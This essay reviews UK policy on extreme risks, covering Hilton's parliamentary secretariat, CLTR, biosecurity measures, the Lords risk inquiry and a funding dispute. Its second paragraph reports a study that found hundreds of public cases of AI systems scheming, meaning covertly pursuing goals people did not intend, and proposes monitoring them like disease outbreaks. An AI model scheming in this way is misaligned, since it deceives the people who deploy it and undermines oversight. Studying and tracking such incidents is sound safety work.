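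CLTR's more recent work is closer to Hilton's 2019 list than the AI chapter was. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarised CLTR's September 2025 report, which warned that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and depended heavily on voluntary commitments from AI companies. The regulator Hilton proposed would have had such powers. In February 2026 CLTR followed the report with a paper on how the government could manage the risk of losing control of AI.

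CLTR's researchers have also revived something like the shared record of failures, which Hilton had come to see as merely useful. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched public information for cases of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that people did not intend. They argued that laboratory tests can produce behaviour that may never occur in ordinary use. According to Common Dreams, an American news site, they found hundreds of incidents, most of them low-stakes, and wanted governments to monitor such cases as they monitor disease outbreaks.

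Health officials can estimate how common an infection is by testing a sample of the population. Public reports of AI misbehaviour don't allow a similar estimate of how often AI systems scheme, because they overrepresent striking cases and nobody knows how many uneventful uses there were for each one. Hundreds of reports are still a good reason to investigate further. A government body with access to companies' own records could make a much better estimate, which is the best argument for creating one.

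### Biosecurity

Ord and colleagues thought that pandemics caused by an attack or a laboratory accident were a greater threat this century than natural ones. Yet the government's main security review of 2021 barely mentioned these two causes and gave nuclear weapons far more attention.

The first proposal from Ord and colleagues was to make one body responsible for every kind of biological threat, at a cost of £1 million a year. They thought a new national centre would be ideal, but that the then recently announced UK Health Security Agency could also do the job. The government took up part of this in its 2023 Biological Security Strategy. According to the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025), biosecurity now has a lead minister and a coordinating unit in the Cabinet Office. But the Cabinet Office leads on only four of the strategy's fifteen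 main outcomes, and departments such as health, defence and environment lead on others. The unit is more a coordinator than the single responsible body that Ord and colleagues wanted.

The most technical proposal concerned clinical metagenomics, in which a laboratory sequences all the genetic material in a patient's sample and compares it with a database of known pathogens. This method can detect a disease that no doctor thought to test for. With Covid-19, it would have shown a new virus whose closest match was SARS. Ord and colleagues proposed a £3 million prize for the first team to turn the raw data into results doctors could use. They argued that prizes are cheap because competitors overestimate their chances and collectively spend a lot of their own money.

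The government put the technology into hospitals instead. By July 2025 ten NHS trusts were taking part in a programme that identifies respiratory infections in hours rather than days, and ministers hoped to expand it to up to thirty. This is arguably better than the prize, because even good software cannot detect an outbreak unless hospitals routinely collect and sequence samples.

The third proposal was to create a Biosecurity Leadership Council, where officials, scientists and companies would develop policy together. It also called for a liaison officer to connect biologists with the security services. In 2023 the government set up a Biological Security Leadership Council, which it later renamed the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel. The panel had met six times by July 2025. The government's report does not mention a liaison officer.

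Ord and colleagues also wanted companies that make DNA to order to screen every request for dangerous pathogens. They were less clear about whether screening should be compulsory. They wrote that companies should "be required" to follow screening guidelines, but also that Britain should push for regulation if self-regulation did not achieve full coverage. The government published voluntary guidance on the panel's recommendation, and in July 2025 it was still keeping open the option of making the guidance law. The weakness of voluntary screening is that a terrorist can order from a company that doesn't screen.

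The government has therefore done more of what *Future Proof* proposed on biosecurity than on AI regulation, but it might have taken some of the biosecurity measures without the report. A parliamentary committee had called for a national biosecurity centre in December 2020, and by March 2021 the government was deciding who should be responsible. The council's name is weak evidence of the report's influence, because Ord and colleagues had suggested copying the existing Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, which the government could also have used as its model.

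The best evidence of a direct link is a sentence in Pat McFadden's foreword to the 2025 report. McFadden, then the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, praised metagenomic sequencing because it might detect "new, unexpected pathogens in the first few patients who become infected", instead of after a delay of months. *Future Proof* contains the same eleven words and draws the same contrast. Whoever drafted the foreword almost certainly took the sentence from *Future Proof* or from another text with the same wording. This is much stronger evidence of contact than a similar policy would be, but it only shows how the government came to describe the hospital programme and doesn't explain why it paid for it.

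## Policy influence: the resilience consultation, its results and Hilton's own assessment

The risk-management proposals reached ministers in 2021 through a House of Lords inquiry and a public consultation on national resilience. Hilton helped bring about the inquiry and gave evidence to it. His influence on the consultation was probably small.

### The Lords inquiry

In April 2020 the House of Lords agreed to set up a one-year committee on how Britain assesses and plans for risks. Lord Rees had pressed for it with the support of sixteen other members of the APPG for Future Generations. In its first impact report, the APPG counted this as its one significant success and acknowledged that it had not yet changed any policy or law. It also cited research finding that governments carry out about 40% of select committees' recommendations.

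The committee took evidence from 85 witnesses and received 99 written submissions. Hilton, Ord and CSER all sent evidence, and Nelson and Millett appeared in person, but CLTR is not on the list of witnesses. Three of the committee's twelve members declared links with CSER: Rees, and two peers who were visiting researchers there.

In December 2021 the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, in which it concluded that the NSRA was not rigorous enough "to justify the confidence placed in it". The committee wanted a five-year horizon, with a further fifteen-year assessment for unlikely and slow-moving risks. It also wanted several scenarios where a risk could take different forms, and ratings of vulnerability as well as likelihood. Hilton had asked for much the same, but so many people gave evidence that the similarity does not show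 whose arguments persuaded the committee.

The committee also called for a Government Chief Risk Officer, but gave the post a different job from the one in Ord's scheme, which kept oversight and audit separate. The committee's officer would run an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, which would both set standards and audit departments against them. Those audits would not show whether the standards themselves were high enough. If the office told hospitals to keep three days of fuel, for example, every hospital that did so would pass, even though that would be too little for a three-week blackout.

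Ord, Mercer and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, returned to this point in 2022 in CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*. They welcomed the committee's report but called a clear distinction between oversight and independent review "fundamental". Although Britain did not yet have a chief risk officer, they also wanted it to persuade other countries to adopt the same model, with annual meetings of chief risk officers and perhaps eventually a treaty.

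### The consultation

In March 2021 the government published the Integrated Review, its main statement of security and foreign policy. It promised "to review our approach to risk assessment" and to write a resilience strategy. The Cabinet Office's *National Resilience Strategy* consultation ran from 13 July to 27 September. Penny Mordaunt, the minister who launched it, said the government needed to follow the work of bodies such as the Future of Humanity Institute. Brian and Hilton thought she had borrowed central themes from *Future Proof* for her speech.

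The consultation document was much less encouraging about the worst risks. Officials wrote that it might "not be practicable" for government to plan for statistically unlikely existential risks, and expected outside bodies such as CSER to monitor them. Eight CSER researchers objected in the centre's submission, *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke et al., 2021). They agreed that some dangers, such as exploding stars, are too rare to plan for, but cited models in which the chance of nuclear war may be as high as 1.17% a year, or nearly 60% over the life of a child born in 2021. This is a high-end estimate, but a much lower one would still justify planning. They also asked what the government would do if CSER reported that one of the risks it monitored had suddenly grown.

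Much of *Future Proof* reached the consultation through this submission. Maas and colleagues endorsed its proposals for a single body responsible for biological threats, a government red team and the tracking of AI progress, among others. Two of the submission's eight authors, Belfield and Whittlestone, had contributed to *Future Proof*. Hilton was not among them, and no submission by him appears to be public. The government's summary does not name respondents, so he may have sent one. Brian and Hilton called the secretariat's influence on the consultation "likely small but non-zero" and said they had no evidence for it.

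The UK government received 385 responses. Its *Public Response to Resilience Strategy* reports that 82% of those who used the online form thought more could be done to assess risk. This is weak support for Hilton's programme, because many respondents were councils, emergency services and businesses, whose complaints about risk assessment could be quite different from his, and the summary does not mention catastrophic risks or a Chief Risk Officer.

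Officials had promised the strategy for spring 2022. In March the government replied to the Lords in *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (UK Government, 2022), agreeing with the "spirit" of the committee's report. The strategy appeared in December as the UK Government Resilience Framework. A month later, committee member Mair (2023) said in *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* that ministers had accepted most of the recommendations and that much of the Framework embraced the principle of strengthening national resilience, which a government can do without giving anyone new powers.

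### What had changed by 2026

Hilton checked the results in his December 2025 retrospective. He relied on public documents and warned that officials might have made further improvements that those documents did not show.

| Reform | What the Lords committee wanted | What Hilton found in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Five years, and fifteen for some risks | Five years for some risks |
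| Scenarios | Several where a risk could take different forms | Less reliance on a single worst case |
| Very unlikely risks | A separate long-term assessment | Still missing from the public register |
| One accountable official | A Chief Risk Officer | A Head of Resilience without statutory powers |
| Independent audit | Yearly audits by a new office | A promise of more outside scrutiny |

The NSRA has improved most. Hilton called the change "noticeable" and thought the assessment had become more detailed and comprehensive. But its longer time horizon is partly a return to earlier practice, because officials had used five years until 2019. The public register still left out supervolcanoes and AI. Hilton acknowledged that the internal assessment might include them, since the government discussed AI in other security documents and was funding safety research.

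He was less consistent about accountability. In his summary he mentions "some improvements", but in his detailed review he calls them "minimal", which fits his evidence better. The Cabinet Office has a new Resilience Director and a Head of Resilience, but Hilton found that the role had no statutory powers and no oversight of risk management. If a minister refused to pay for a plan for a long blackout, these officials could do little more than the Civil Contingencies Secretariat could in 2020.

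Progress on independent audit has consisted mostly of promises. In 2023 the previous government said it would invite outside experts to challenge the NSRA, but Hilton saw no sign that it had done so. It did revise the Orange Book, its risk management guidance, to help departments check their own arrangements. In July 2025 the present government promised more outside scrutiny and red-teaming. Hilton found no public change to the spending rules, which the Lords committee had criticised for favouring short-term gains over prevention.

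The Lords returned to the subject in January 2026, when they appointed a Committee on National Resilience and asked it to report by 30 November, according to the Hazards Forum (2026), which sent evidence to the new inquiry.

### How Hilton scored his own influence

Hilton rates policy work with three separate scores. The first, impact, is low, medium or high depending on how far a change advances the organisation's long-term goals. It does not measure whether those goals are good.

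The second is attribution, the organisation's share of all the useful work outsiders did to bring about the change. These shares add up to 100%. The third is the counterfactual score, the probability that the change would not have happened without the organisation. These scores can add up to far more than 100%, because if ten groups each take an essential step, each can claim 100%.

In October 2021 Brian and Hilton rated the impact of the promise to review risk assessment as high, because better assessment would help governments manage extreme risks. They gave the secretariat 85% of the credit for the promise. Their evidence included a November 2020 email in which Cabinet Office staff privately committed to reviewing the method, and a letter from the Deputy National Security Adviser thanking Hilton for contributing to the Integrated Review. They also cited the turnout at the February 2021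 launch of Hilton and Baylon's paper, but the launch took place after the private commitment and so cannot have caused it.

They set the counterfactual score at 67%, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the government would have made the promise anyway. Before writing the paper, they would have put that chance below 10%. They raised it because success had come so easily that officials might already have been planning a review. One in three still seems low, because by November 2020 Covid-19 had shown that the old estimate of 100 deaths was too low, which gave the government a strong reason to review its methods regardless of who asked.

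In 2025 Hilton revised the scores. He combined the review with the creation of the Lords committee and rated the pair together.

| Change | Impact | Attribution | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of risk assessment (in 2025, with the Lords committee) | High, then medium | 85%, then 50% | 67% both times |
| Plans for a Future Generations Commissioner in Scotland | Medium, then low | 95%, then 45% | 95% both times |

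Hilton lowered the attribution scores because other organisations had kept pressing for the committee's recommendations to be adopted, and he named CLTR as one of them. The counterfactual scores should probably have fallen too. In 2021 they measured the chance that the government would not have made a promise without his secretariat. By 2025 Hilton was judging what the government had done since, and some of that would probably have happened without the secretariat because CLTR and others were campaigning for the same reforms.

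The scores also affect how cheap the work looks. The secretariat spent £38,000 in its first fifteen months and £63,500 in the next thirteen. Over those 28 months it counted three successes (the Lords committee, the Scottish plans and the promised review), or roughly one for every £35,000. In September 2022 Hilton told EA Forum readers that the APPG had achieved about one policy change for every $50,000, which is roughly the same amount.

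The three results were a committee and two promises, and none had yet changed how a government managed risk. Counting only the improvement in risk assessment raises the cost to about £100,000. That figure excludes CLTR's much larger budget, some of which paid for the follow-up, as well as unpaid work. The secretariat estimated that its first period would have cost about £80,000 if Hilton and Baylon had been paid what they could earn elsewhere.

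In the same 2022 post, Hilton wrote that, judging by hundreds of past campaigns, a new charity that spends $1 million to $1.5 million has a 10% to 50% chance of achieving a major policy change. This works out at $2 million to $15 million per change, at least forty times his figure for the APPG. The secretariat may have been unusually efficient, but most of the gap probably comes from what he counted as a change.

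Giving What We Can, which advises donors, used to recommend the APPG because an evaluation by the research group Founders Pledge had found a "concrete preliminary impact" on UK policymaking. Brian and Hilton themselves warned in 2021 that such a run of successes might not last, and the retrospective lists no UK policy changes after it.

### The dispute over funding

In August 2022 Hilton argued on the EA Forum that the Long-Term Future Fund, which had helped pay for his secretariat, invited policy applications but hardly ever funded new policy projects. He knew of five seemingly competent applicants whom the fund had turned down. Its staff had told him they set a higher bar for policy work, and some applicants had heard only that an anonymous adviser had vetoed them. Hilton had applied to the fund himself, so he was not a neutral observer.

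Hilton suspected that the real disagreement was about risk. Funders seemed to want very senior people to run policy projects, and they let outside experts block proposals. He thought it safer to choose cautious projects and plan for what could go wrong, since senior people often bring political baggage. If several experts with different views can each block a project, almost nothing gets through. He added that refusing to fund projects also has risks, such as missing the chance for reform that Covid-19 had created.

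Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, had interviewed Hilton and thought the post caricatured his questions. He had wanted to know how a project would overcome the obstacles that people in policy themselves describe, and he asked AI alignment researchers similar questions. He thought the fund had to be free to conclude that policy work in general was a poor use of its money.

Habryka said he was probably the most sceptical of the managers. He had seen many attempts to do analysis inside government, or to get able people into it, fail. People who worked there often told him they found it hard to think clearly. He also thought placing allies in government was somewhat uncooperative and bad for the movement's own thinking. He did not think policy work had yet achieved any real success for the long-term future. In his view, alignment research had made little progress either, but some of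 it was more likely to work, and a weak alignment project was less likely to do damage. He later clarified that only some of these objections applied to Hilton's work, and a colleague added that Habryka had assessed almost none of the fund's policy applications.

Hilton replied that the fund's grant to the APPG had led to better policy, particularly on risk management, and that CLTR was also doing impactful work. He admitted that he was biased.

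Asya Bergal, who led the fund, confirmed much of what Hilton had said but noted a distinction he had missed. The fund regularly paid for policy research, but was much more selective about projects that dealt directly with policymakers. It had backed three of these in the past year, two of them new. She was cautious because such a project might promote a harmful policy, turn an issue into a party quarrel, convince officials that people who worry about the long-term future are incompetent, or discourage better groups from entering the same field. She later called the first two dangers very unlikely for most grants, and was more concerned about the others.

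Bergal relied on advisers who worked in policy because they knew more than she did and would suffer if a clumsy newcomer damaged the field's reputation. She acknowledged that they disagreed a lot, so the choice of adviser could decide the result. She also doubted the benefits of the many rejected projects that concerned AI, because she did not think anyone had very good concrete requests to make of policymakers about it.

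About a month later Hilton answered that there was no shortage of proposals and pointed to *Future Proof* and a database of more than 250 ideas. He agreed that AI policy in Britain had little chance of preventing a catastrophe, but said none of the applications he knew of had focused on AI. He estimated that AI posed about three times as much risk as pandemics and unknown dangers, but thought UK policy could reduce those other risks about six times as easily. These figures, which he did not derive from data, imply that a pound spent on pandemics and unknown dangers would do twice as much good as one spent on AI.

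Later evidence shows that the NSRA improved, so Habryka's view that policy work had achieved nothing looks too harsh. But the public register still omits several of the risks the fund cared about most, and a better assessment of floods or power cuts would not have changed Habryka's mind.

### Hilton's verdict in 2025

Hilton concluded that Britain had made "incremental, although not transformative" changes. He was proud of what a small team had achieved, but less had changed than he had hoped. One lesson was that a promise from government needs years of follow-up, which his own organisation could not provide. The APPG lost its registration in March 2024 after a family emergency left Baylon unable to run it, and it did not restart until November 2025. Hilton had expected to find that its gains had faded and was relieved that other groups had continued the work.

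In 2019 he had preferred better institutions to narrow policies, but he now leaned more towards specific requests and thought that work on particular risks might have achieved more. The record offers some support for this. Officials lengthened the NSRA's horizon for some risks, which was a precise technical request, but the government still has no Chief Risk Officer, a role that would have changed how the whole of government works.

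Choosing the right request is easier in hindsight. In 2022 Hilton thought British politicians would not discuss AI risk, and Bergal saw no good requests to make. The government set up its AI Safety Institute the following year. Someone who took their advice on specific policies in 2022 would probably have ignored AI risk just before ministers moved faster on it than on any other subject.

Few readers examined his conclusions. The retrospective has 46 points on weeatquince's list of posts, compared with 124 for the complaint about funding. The only commenter on the retrospective suggested that he explain at the start what the APPG was.
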